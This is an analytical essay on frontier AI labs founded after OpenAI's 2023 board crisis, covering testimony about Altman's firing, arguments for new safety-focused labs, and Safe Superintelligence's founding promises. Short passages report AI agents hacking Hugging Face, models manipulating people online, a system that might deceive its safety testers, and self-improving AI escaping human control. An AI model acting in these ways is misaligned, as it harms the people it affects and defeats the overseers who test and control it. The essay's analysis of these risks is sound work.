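# Frontier AI labs founded after the 2023 OpenAI board crisis

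## The 2023 board crisis at OpenAI and who left

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back five days later. Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati and Emmett Shear all played leading parts in those five days and have since started AI companies, as have several senior researchers from other large developers. Most of these founders talk about safety, but only some have argued that advanced AI would be more dangerous without their company.

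A frontier lab is a company that trains general AI models near the strongest available, or that has obtained the money and computing power to try. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. People at OpenAI also use the looser term AGI, or artificial general intelligence, for AI that matches or beats people at most kinds of work.

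OpenAI's unusual structure made Altman's firing possible. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit company to raise capital, and the nonprofit's board kept control. By November 2023 that board had six members, three of whom worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Sutskever. The other three were independent directors without equity: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Three more directors had resigned earlier in the year. The bylaws let a majority remove a director without notice or a formal meeting, so four votes were enough.

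### Five days in November

The four directors other than Altman and Brockman signed a document on Thursday 16 November. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that it ended Altman's employment and made Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Altman learned of it on a video call around noon the next day. In an announcement that day (OpenAI, 2023), the directors wrote that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave no examples and did not cite safety as a reason. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. He resigned within hours, and several senior researchers also resigned.

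Over the weekend, investors including Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, pressed for Altman's return. The directors meanwhile heard a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival lab whose leaders would take over both companies. Sutskever later testified that he was "very unhappy" about the idea and that his fellow directors were "a lot more supportive". He did not know which side had approached the other first. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

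On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Murati was by then working to bring them back. The board publicly stood by its decision and replaced her with Shear, the former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between that evening and Monday morning, in one of which she called Shear "rando twitch guy".

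On Monday, staff signed a letter threatening to quit and follow Altman to a new Microsoft subsidiary unless the directors resigned. By one count, 745 of about 770 employees signed. Murati's name came first. Sutskever, who had approved the firing four days earlier, also signed and publicly apologised. He has since testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). Signing did not always mean confidence in Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the court in 2026 that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

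The two sides settled by 22 November. Altman returned as chief executive, replacing Shear, who had held the job for about three days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined as chairman, along with the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman accepted an outside investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. OpenAI released no written report.

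### What witnesses have said under oath

Most of the public evidence about the firing comes from Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit, which accused Altman and others of turning a charity into a business for their own profit. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. His lawyers wanted the firing in evidence because it damaged Altman's credibility, while OpenAI's lawyers had reason to make the directors look careless. Both aims are worth keeping in mind when reading the testimony.

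In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* of 1 October 2025, Sutskever confirms that he wrote a 52-page memo about Altman and sent it to the three independent directors, who had asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept the discussions from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear". On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. He testified that he had thought the appropriate action was "termination". He had been considering it for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman, which Musk's lawyers had not obtained by the time of the deposition.

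The memo's weak point is its sourcing. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, questioned Sutskever about passage after passage that relied on Murati's word. For example, he had written that Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he never checked with Lightcap. He also didn't speak to several other colleagues the memo named as knowing about the events, and said "It didn't occur to me."

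He now says he has learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", but this falls short of a retraction. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no. When she asked whether relying on secondhand knowledge had been a mistake, he said only that such knowledge can be useful and is "an invitation for further investigation". He criticized the board more bluntly, calling its process "rushed" and its members inexperienced. He still owned a stake in OpenAI that he valued at about $7 billion in May 2026, and he believed the company was probably paying his legal fees. These interests gave him reason to go easy on OpenAI, which makes the accusations he stood by somewhat more credible.

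The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, and jurors watched Murati's recorded testimony on 6 May. She said that Altman was "creating chaos" and told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). When asked whether she had thought him honest by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and answered "Not always", The Standard reported. Yet she had wanted him to stay, and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared the company would fall apart. She had already sent Altman a written list of complaints in September 2022. The passages Field quotes concern constantly shifting priorities, pressure to do everything fast, and a goal of $100 million in revenue.

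In Toner's account, the events leading to the firing began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns. She testified that his complaints and Murati's materially advanced the board's own concerns, and that there was "no one single cause" but "a pattern of behavior" involving honesty and resistance to oversight. She was scathing about Murati, who she said had supplied much of the case against Altman but then declined to tell her own staff that she had. Toner said Murati was waiting for others to settle the matter and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner also said she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live, add that this did not surprise her because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

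McCauley's recorded testimony followed on 7 May. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She listed resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior staff had brought to the board, and she described a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. Sutskever testified four days later. He repeated the substance of his memo and said that the way Altman behaved did not help with any "grand goal", safe AGI among them, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

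Altman denied the central charge, testifying, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and citing "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Two men who had not been on the board that fired him gave him some support. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, said Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings, and Taylor said Altman had been forthright about his outside investments.

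The court never decided who was right about any of this, and there is no judicial finding on Altman's honesty despite the large body of sworn testimony about it. On 18 May, a nine-person advisory jury found after less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims the same day, as reported in AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

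### Safety, candour and management

One episode in Sutskever's memo helps show how much of the dispute was about safety. In 2023, OpenAI's internal Deployment Safety Board (DSB) reviewed new models before release, and the company was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of its main model. Sutskever gave the episode its own section, and in the heading he accused Altman of lying to Murati about what "Jason" (Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer) thought of the DSB.

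Murati is the best witness, since she spoke to both Altman and Kwon. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, describes her testimony about a new model that, judging by the details, must be GPT-4 Turbo. Altman told her the legal department had decided that the model did not need to go through the safety board. She asked Kwon, found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", and made sure the model went through the board to be safe. She testified under oath that Altman had not been telling the truth.

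Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that none was required. Murati's account contradicts the first claim. Sutskever did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB or whether Altman had wanted it to, and he had never asked Kwon. "I got this information from Mira, and I believed it," he said.

The evidence that an unreviewed model reached the public is poor. There is fairly good evidence that Altman misreported a legal opinion about a safety check, though it depends heavily on one witness. Judged by outcomes, the misreporting could seem unimportant, because the review took place and nothing went wrong. But David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert on nonprofits, said that, assuming Molo's version was true, a board could not accept such conduct even if the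 model turned out to be safe. His reasoning still applies after the correction about the review, because directors who do not work at a company learn about its safety checks mainly from its managers and cannot do their job if the chief executive's reports are unreliable.

The rest of the testimony fits this reading. Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related". Shear, while running OpenAI, denied that a disagreement over safety had led to Altman's removal. Toner's statement that there was "no one single cause" is also hard to reconcile with a rumour from the week of the firing that staff had alarmed the board with news of a research breakthrough called Q*.

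Safety was still part of the dispute. McCauley said that the board's doubts about its oversight came at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". During the crisis, Murati texted Altman that the directors did not care if everyone quit, so long as his "hand" was not "on agi". In 2024 Toner said publicly that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. These directors were judging whether they could believe the man in charge of a technology they considered dangerous, and do not seem to have been judging a particular model or choosing between research plans. Someone could therefore be certain that Altman should not run OpenAI without having a theory of how a different company would make AI safer.

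### Who left, and what they founded

People who worked on safety left OpenAI after the crisis, and some said why. Campbell testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, and that the company had turned from research towards products. By the end of 2024 OpenAI had disbanded both her team, which studied how to prepare for AGI, and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. About half of her team left rather than take other jobs at the company.

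Sutskever testified in a deposition that he left OpenAI because he had "a big new vision" that seemed better suited to a new company. Asked for that company's purpose, he said, "To do a new and different kind of research." His explanation did not mention safety or Altman, but its brevity proves little, because depositions are poorly suited to long explanations and his lawyer was objecting to many questions. The public case he made for the company in 2024 is better evidence of what he meant.

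The main dates are these:

- July 2023: Elon Musk announces xAI.
- November 2023: Emmett Shear hands OpenAI back to Altman. He later co-founds Softmax, a company that works on alignment.
- May 2024: Ilya Sutskever resigns from OpenAI. He announces Safe Superintelligence the same year.
- 25 September 2024: Mira Murati resigns, alongside the research vice-president Barret Zoph, as Hetzner (2024), in *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*, reported the next day. She goes on to found Thinking Machines Lab.

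xAI came four months before the crisis, so the crisis cannot have caused it. It belongs in the comparison because Musk, too, had helped to found OpenAI and fallen out with Altman, and because he offered a safety argument for his new company, namely that an AI which seeks the truth will be safe. xAI, now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, has also been releasing models for long enough that outsiders can set its conduct beside that argument.

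## The safety argument for founding a new lab, and how to test it

Distrust of Sam Altman was a reason to leave OpenAI, but starting another company to build the same technology needs further justification. The fullest one comes from Anthropic, which Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other people who had worked at OpenAI started in 2021. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values the company wants its AI model Claude to have, Anthropic calls its strategy a "calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

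The bet rests on six claims:

1. Someone will build superintelligence whether or not the new lab exists.
2. The risk depends on who builds it.
3. The companies already trying to build it are not careful enough.
4. A new company can reach the frontier.
5. The new company will stay careful when competitors and investors put pressure on it.
6. Its arrival will not speed up everyone else so much that the harm outweighs the good.

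### Whether someone will build it anyway, and whether it matters who

People who think superintelligence is inevitable usually point to international competition. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, because the economic and military rewards are so large and nobody could enforce a halt. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2026) rejects both this argument and the commercial version, in which each American company must build superintelligence first because only it would use the technology morally. If he is right that no country or company is prepared to build AI safely, winning the race does not solve the safety problem.

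The companies have weakened the claim themselves, because people who ask for a slowdown presumably think one is possible. By June 2026 Anthropic wanted AI labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In September Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over the risk of human extinction. The heads of frontier companies called for a slowdown in the following days, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*.

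They answer that it would have to include everyone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's stock-market filing as ruling out a unilateral slowdown. Bengio himself doubts that governments will regulate enough in time. The forecast is therefore defensible, but it is partly self-fulfilling, since every lab that enters because it believes the race cannot be stopped makes the race harder to stop. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that he is unsure whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because others would do it worse. But he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to "change the circumstances". Outsiders can partly check whether a lab is trying, for example by looking at which laws it supports.

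MIRI also disputes that the choice of builder matters much. *The Problem* (2024) argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction", so a careful company using those methods would fail along with a careless one. MIRI puts its hopes in governments, which it thinks could still prevent the catastrophe with a sufficiently aggressive policy response.

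Anthropic had already answered an objection of this kind in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which describes three possible worlds. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely enough to align advanced AI, and Anthropic's work matters less. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but a large research effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than its makers, and Anthropic's job would be to gather evidence of this and warn others. On this account, who builds superintelligence matters most if alignment is hard but solvable, so a founder who thinks it is easy or close to impossible needs some other reason to start a lab.

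Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic to work on Claude's constitution, holds a position between the company's and MIRI's. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. Yet he feels worse about today's AI industry without Anthropic than with it, which is consistent with his other views because some labs could be more dangerous than others even if all of them are dangerous.

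Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology, former employees told Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. More recent evidence suggests that labs give safety too little attention for a reason that has little to do with particular leaders. Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition "pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety". He cites hundreds of OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic models manipulating people online. He says Anthropic has avoided anything as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck.

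Benton's explanation supports the claim that existing labs are not careful enough, but it also weakens the case for founding a new one, because if competition causes the carelessness, a new lab will face the same competition. Founders after 2023 also have to explain why they did not join Anthropic, which already claimed to be the careful lab. They could answer that Anthropic failed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider it "the most likely company to get everyone killed". A spokesperson replied that Anthropic has tried to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially. But someone who agrees with those researchers could just as well conclude that founding safety-minded labs does not work.

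### Reaching the frontier and staying careful

The cost of entry has risen enormously since 2023, when Anthropic wrote that training a leading system cost far less than "big science" projects such as the Hubble Space Telescope. By October 2026, Anthropic had committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its filing. Some labs founded since the OpenAI crisis have raised billions of dollars, a small fraction of that amount.

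A new lab can hope to find a method that needs less money. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is developing a design called Scientist AI, built around a system that makes honest predictions and does not pursue goals of its own. He has more recently extended the design so the predictor can also act as an agent. Critics mentioned in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, say that frontier systems advance so fast, and cost so much to match, that his design may come too late to matter. Bengio replies that it need not cost more, could be built in stages, and might be more capable as well as more honest. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero, about one four-thousandth of Anthropic's computing commitments, and Bengio says he has a plan to secure billions more. He may be right about the design, but nobody has yet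 shown that a cheaper and safer method can keep up with frontier systems.

Anthropic also provides the best available evidence on whether a safety-minded company stays careful. In 2023 it planned to promise that it would develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and it put such promises into its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy is a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In early 2026, the policy's third version dropped Anthropic's promises to slow down or stop on its own when it could not show that the risk was under control. *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, from the Center for AI Safety, described this as the removal of a core safety commitment.

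Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included this change in a list of Anthropic's failings in October 2026, and Dario Amodei answered him publicly. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed choices that had lost the company money or political goodwill: backing SB 53 (a California law on frontier AI), delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and filtering biological questions aggressively. Mowshowitz accepts that the company lost money or goodwill through these choices, but thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them.

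Both lists can be accurate. A company can keep spending on safety in many ways and still give up the promise that would cost it most, which is to stop while its rivals continue. The claim that a new lab will stay careful under pressure depends on whether it would keep that promise.

In an interview that a reader quoted beneath Carlsmith's essay, Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, explained why such a promise is hard to keep. Speaking only for himself, he said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask whether a pause might persuade governments and other companies to act, or whether they might laugh and carry on. This is reasonable, but it makes a lab's caution depend on its guess about how others would react, and outsiders can't check that guess in advance. Public shareholders now add to the pressure.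 In *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026), critics said the company's stock-market listing in November 2026 would test its commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success.

### The race objection

Even a new lab that behaves well can make AI more dangerous. Rivals may shorten their testing to stay ahead of it, investors may put more money into the whole field, and the lab's discoveries may spread. Anthropic acknowledged the problem in 2023, writing that it had to avoid hastening dangerous technology, but that safety researchers who stayed far behind the frontier would make much slower progress on vital work.

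As a precaution, Anthropic at that time generally did not publish research that made AI more capable. It also delayed the release of Claude. After training the first version in spring 2022, it used the model for safety research and released it to the public only once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

In 2026, Amodei's argument had a different emphasis. He told Calvin that Anthropic aims for a "race to the top", in which one company's good conduct raises standards across the industry, and that these methods are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". Calvin had cited a company comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, but the comment follows fairly naturally from his theory. If influence comes from being at the frontier, a lab has a safety reason to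 keep up with every advance, and the restraint of 2022 becomes hard to justify.

In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, more than 1,000 signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control and then racing to build it first, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. One signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, River AI.

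Carlsmith's defence is the most careful because he grants the objection's main point, that Anthropic worsens the race and brings dangerous AI closer. He thinks the good that a frontier company is unusually well placed to do outweighs this harm. Such a company can show others how to evaluate danger, share credible evidence of it, and support appropriate regulation. He is less sure of this balance than he would like to be. Neither he nor his opponents can observe how fast the other labs would have gone without Anthropic.

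### A worked calculation

Simple arithmetic shows how large the speed-up must be to cancel the benefit. Suppose an existing lab would cause a catastrophe with probability *r* if it reached superintelligence first, and the new lab would with a lower probability *s*. The new lab has a chance *q* of getting there first, and its entry makes the others hurry, which adds *a* to their risk.

Without the new lab, the total risk is *r*. With it, the total is:

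*qs* + (1 − *q*)(*r* + *a*)

Subtracting *r* gives the change that the new lab causes:

(1 − *q*)*a* − *q*(*r* − *s*)

A new lab's entry reduces the total risk when the benefit of having a safer winner (the right-hand term) is larger than the harm from a faster race (the left-hand term). That harm counts only if an existing lab wins.

If *r* = 20%, *s* = 10% and *q* = 10%, the new lab is half as dangerous as the others and has a one in ten chance of winning. The benefit is 10% of 10 percentage points, or 1 point. The harm is 90% of *a*, so the two balance when *a* is about 1.1 points. If the new lab's entry raises the other labs' risk from 20% to more than about 21.1%, the world would have been safer without it. If *a* is 3 points, entry raises the total risk from 20% to 21.7%.

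Other assumptions give different break-even points:

| Existing labs' risk (*r*) | New lab's risk (*s*) | New lab's chance of being first (*q*) | Break-even added risk (*a*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 1.1 points |
| 20% | 10% | 2% | 0.2 points |
| 20% | 10% | 30% | 4.3 points |
| 20% | 18% | 10% | 0.2 points |
| 95% | 90% | 10% | 0.6 points |

A lab has almost no room for error if it has little chance of winning, however careful it is, or if it is only slightly safer than its rivals. The last row roughly represents the view of someone nearly as pessimistic as MIRI, who thinks good intentions barely change the outcome.

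Nobody knows the inputs well enough to use the formula as a forecast. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Scott Alexander, 2026) reports that in a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. MIRI quotes two estimates by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, one of 10% within 20 years and one of more than 50%. When one expert's estimates differ by more than 40 points, no one can say with confidence whether a new company adds more or less than 1.1 points.

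### What the calculation leaves out

The largest omission is the new lab's influence on rivals. In the main example, the chance of a safer winner lowers the total risk by 1 point. If the new lab also led the others to cut their own risk from 20% to 19%, the total would fall by a further 0.9 points. A small lab therefore probably does most of its good or harm through how other companies respond. This is why so much of Amodei's case depends on the race to the top. It is also why backing a law like SB 53 is better evidence than setting an example, since a law binds rivals regardless of what they think of the company that supported it.

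A lab that publishes a useful alignment method also lowers the risk at every company that adopts it, even if the lab never comes close to winning. But some safety methods also make AI more useful and so more profitable. Anthropic noted in 2023 that researchers still disagreed about whether training models on human ratings of their answers, one of the best-known methods, counted as safety research.

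The founders' departure can also change *r*, because an existing lab may become less careful when safety researchers leave. The formula does not count this effect against the new lab. Carlsmith raises a related worry that Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's safety talent.

Government action could matter more than any of these. In June 2026, OpenAI argued that democratic governments must decide the rules, not "private companies acting alone" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Binding rules would lower every lab's risk and narrow the gap between careful and careless labs, which would weaken the case for a new one. A new lab could help bring about such rules by showing officials evidence of danger, but it could also lobby for weak ones. Calvin criticised Anthropic for a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the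 federal government to block a dangerous system.

The formula also compares founding a lab with doing nothing, although founders have other choices. Bengio admits there are real reasons to stay at a frontier company, including access to information and resources, but he urges researchers who put safety first to leave and join non-profits like his. Founders who reject his advice should still explain why a new company is better than working for a regulator, an independent evaluator or a non-profit.

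### Public reasons and private motives

A founding is safety-justified if the founders publicly argue that a new company is needed to lower the risk from advanced AI and explain how it will do so. Safety language means statements about safety that almost any AI company could make and that do not explain why this one had to exist.

Anthropic has offered both safety language and a safety justification. The language is in its mission, which it describes as making sure the world "safely makes the transition through transformative AI". This is hard to tell apart from OpenAI's aim of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The justification came in 2023, when Anthropic said a major reason it exists is that some safety research is possible only on the largest models, and that this requires an institution that can both work with such models and put safety first. This argument could be wrong,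 and a critic can say where, for example by showing that smaller models are enough for the research.

A safety justification can still be too narrow. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that Anthropic has always focused on distant catastrophes over harm from today's chatbots. In *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says the company is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

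The founders' sincerity is a separate question. Some of Nolan's sources said that personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei also played a part in Anthropic's founding. That does not make the safety case false, because people often leave a job for several reasons and publicly give the most respectable one. Alexander argues that the warnings are not a sales trick, since the leaders of AI companies were giving them before they had companies, and in some cases before there was an industry. These early warnings are good evidence that the leaders are sincere, but not that their companies make anyone safer.

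Owning shares in a lab complicates even a sincere commitment to safety. When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, a reader objected that people who judge whether a model is dangerous should not stand to lose a fortune if they decide that it is. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He planned to accept the shares for now, partly so that he could give money away and partly for his own security and freedom, but would reconsider if his role changed. Most founders own far more, and few have been as open about this conflict.

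### Four questions to put to each lab

Since motives are so hard to establish, it is more useful to ask about things that leave a public record:

1. **Was safety the stated reason a new company was needed?** Expressing concern about AI is not enough. The founders must have said what existing companies could not or would not do.
2. **Did they name a mechanism?** They should have explained how the company would lower the risk, whether through a technical method, a form of ownership, a limit on products or influence on others.
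3. **Did they give something up for it?** A company that forgoes revenue, delays a model or accepts a legal restriction has done something that an insincere rival would be less willing to copy. Leaving a well-paid job for shares worth more does not count.
4. **Can outsiders check it?** An observable commitment is a published promise, or a practice, that someone outside the company can confirm was kept.

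A lab that passes the tests of reason and mechanism had a safety justification for its founding, even if its theory is wrong. The public can use the tests of sacrifice and outside checks to judge how far to rely on the lab. A company can do well on outside checks without having been founded for safety reasons, for example by publishing thorough tests of its models.

The hardest case is a lab that is sincere but secretive. Suppose its founders announce that commercial pressure makes other companies careless, so they will release nothing until they have solved alignment. They give up product revenue, but they also publish almost nothing. This case is not purely hypothetical, since Safe Superintelligence is secretive.

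Such a lab passes the tests of reason, mechanism and sacrifice. It may also be justified in not publishing, because its advances would help less careful rivals. Anthropic kept its capabilities research private for the same reason. But outsiders can confirm only that the lab has released no product, which would also be true of a lab with nothing worth releasing. They cannot tell whether its *s* is lower than everyone else's *r*.

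A secret lab gives rivals less to copy, which may keep *a* small, though they can still react to the money it raises and the people it hires. But it also sets no visible example and shares no research, so nearly all of its possible benefit depends on winning the race and turning out to be safer than its rivals.

A secret lab could let the public check some of its safety claims without revealing how its systems work. In 2023 Anthropic planned to keep its capabilities research private while letting an independent organisation evaluate its models. A secret lab could do the same, and could also publish its rules for stopping and the names of those with power to enforce them. If it does none of this, the public can rely only on the founders' word. OpenAI's directors had much better access in 2023 than the public would have to such a lab, and still concluded that they could not rely on what their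 chief executive told them.

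## Safe Superintelligence's founding promise

Ilya Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) on 19 June 2024, about a month after he left OpenAI and seven months after he helped fire Sam Altman. His co-founders were Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. The company had offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv but no product, and its bare web page carried a statement of just over 200 words.

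That statement is still the main public account of why the company exists. The forecasting company FutureSearch reported in *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) that SSI had released no model, product, paper or research demonstration by mid-November 2026.

### What the founders wrote

In its founding statement, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) describes itself as a "straight-shot" lab with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning that it will build superintelligence without releasing anything before then. Outsiders can check this first promise more easily than any other in the statement, and SSI has kept it so far.

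The founders were less definite when they spoke to reporters that September. Asked whether SSI would release a human-level system before a superintelligent one, Sutskever said it would depend on whether the system was safe and a force for good, and that it was "quite difficult" to offer a definitive plan (Reuters, *Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup*, 2024). Gross, then the chief executive, spoke of "a couple of years" of research and development before SSI brought its product to market (Business Day, 2024).

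The second promise is that SSI will work on safety and capabilities "in tandem". The founders wanted to improve capabilities as quickly as they could, provided that safety "always remains ahead". This limits SSI only if someone there can measure whether safety is ahead and slows the work down when it isn't. The founders didn't say how they would measure this. When Reuters asked how SSI would decide what counts as safe, Sutskever said that this needed a lot of research and that he had no "definitive answers just yet". That was a fair answer in 2024, when there was no agreed test, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether SSI has broken the promise.

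In the same interview, Sutskever also compared SSI's research to climbing a different mountain from the one he had worked on before. At the top, he said, everything people know about AI would change, and "at that point, the most important superintelligence safety work will take place". This is hard to reconcile with safety staying ahead, because it puts the most important safety work after the climb. The two statements are compatible only if SSI would stop at the top and do that work before going any further.

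The founders concluded, "This way, we can scale in peace." Scaling means improving AI by using more computing power and data, an approach Sutskever championed early on. He now thinks the important question is what to scale. The "peace" depends on the founders' promise that safety will always be ahead, in which case more computing power adds no danger. It would also be limited to SSI, because the company can't control how fast others scale.

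Last, the founders wrote that their focus meant no distraction by "management overhead or product cycles", and that their business model kept safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". That business model is hard to identify because the company had nothing to sell. Hetzner (2024), in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*, pointed out that the founders had not explained how they would cover their costs and earn a return for investors, or whether they would cap that return as OpenAI had.

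### Safe like a nuclear reactor

In a Bloomberg interview at the launch, Sutskever said that by "safe" he meant "safe like nuclear safety", not safe as in "trust and safety". GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* explains that internet companies typically use "trust and safety" for their content moderation teams.

Trust and safety teams write rules for what people may do on a service, look for violations, remove material and hear appeals. At an AI company, they might try to stop people from using a chatbot to write scams. They work on a service that is already running, and they expect to make mistakes and correct them.

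People who work on nuclear safety try to prevent rare, irreversible accidents. Sutskever had already used the comparison in an interview with Sven Strohband, transcribed in *Ilya Sutskever's thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*. He said a reactor must not melt down even if there is an earthquake or someone smashes a truck into it. Engineers therefore must anticipate what could go wrong, show that the plant would survive it, and add several independent layers of protection in case one fails. In the United States, the operator also needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps its own inspectors at working plants and can order a shutdown.

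Nuclear safety is a much higher standard than content moderation, and it fits the danger Sutskever has in mind. SSI can't yet meet it. Engineers understand the physics of a meltdown well enough to calculate how close a reactor is to one, but nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligence would fail. Nuclear safety also depends on inspectors who do not work for the operator. Sutskever seemed to accept this in 2023, when he discussed OpenAI's suggestion that an international organisation could set standards for extremely capable systems. SSI's founding statement makes no similar suggestion.

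GZERO Media objects that the definition is too narrow, and asks whether a system would still be safe if it perpetuated racial bias, made things up or deceived its users. Sutskever could answer that he didn't start the company to solve bias and invented facts, though both are real problems. Deception is harder to set aside, because a system that deceives its users might also deceive the people testing it for catastrophic risks.

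### The straight-shot argument

Sutskever told Bloomberg that having no products would spare SSI from "having to be stuck in a competitive rat race". The reasoning is roughly that a company selling AI competes for customers, so it has to release new models on a schedule. A safety test that overruns the schedule costs the company money, so its managers shorten the tests or move researchers and computing power from safety to the product. A lab with nothing to sell has no release schedule, so it can take as long as safety requires.

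OpenAI provides some evidence for the first half of this. Jan Leike, who led its Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned soon after him. According to Hetzner, Leike accused the company of breaking a promise to give the team 20% of its computing power. Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup* that Leike also accused it of letting safety take a back seat to "shiny products".

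The second half is weaker, because customers are only one reason to hurry. Other companies are also trying to build superintelligence, and a lab that cares who gets there first can't take its time, even if it sells nothing. The founders themselves planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible. A lab with a single product may face more pressure to be first, since it has no other business to rely on if it comes second.

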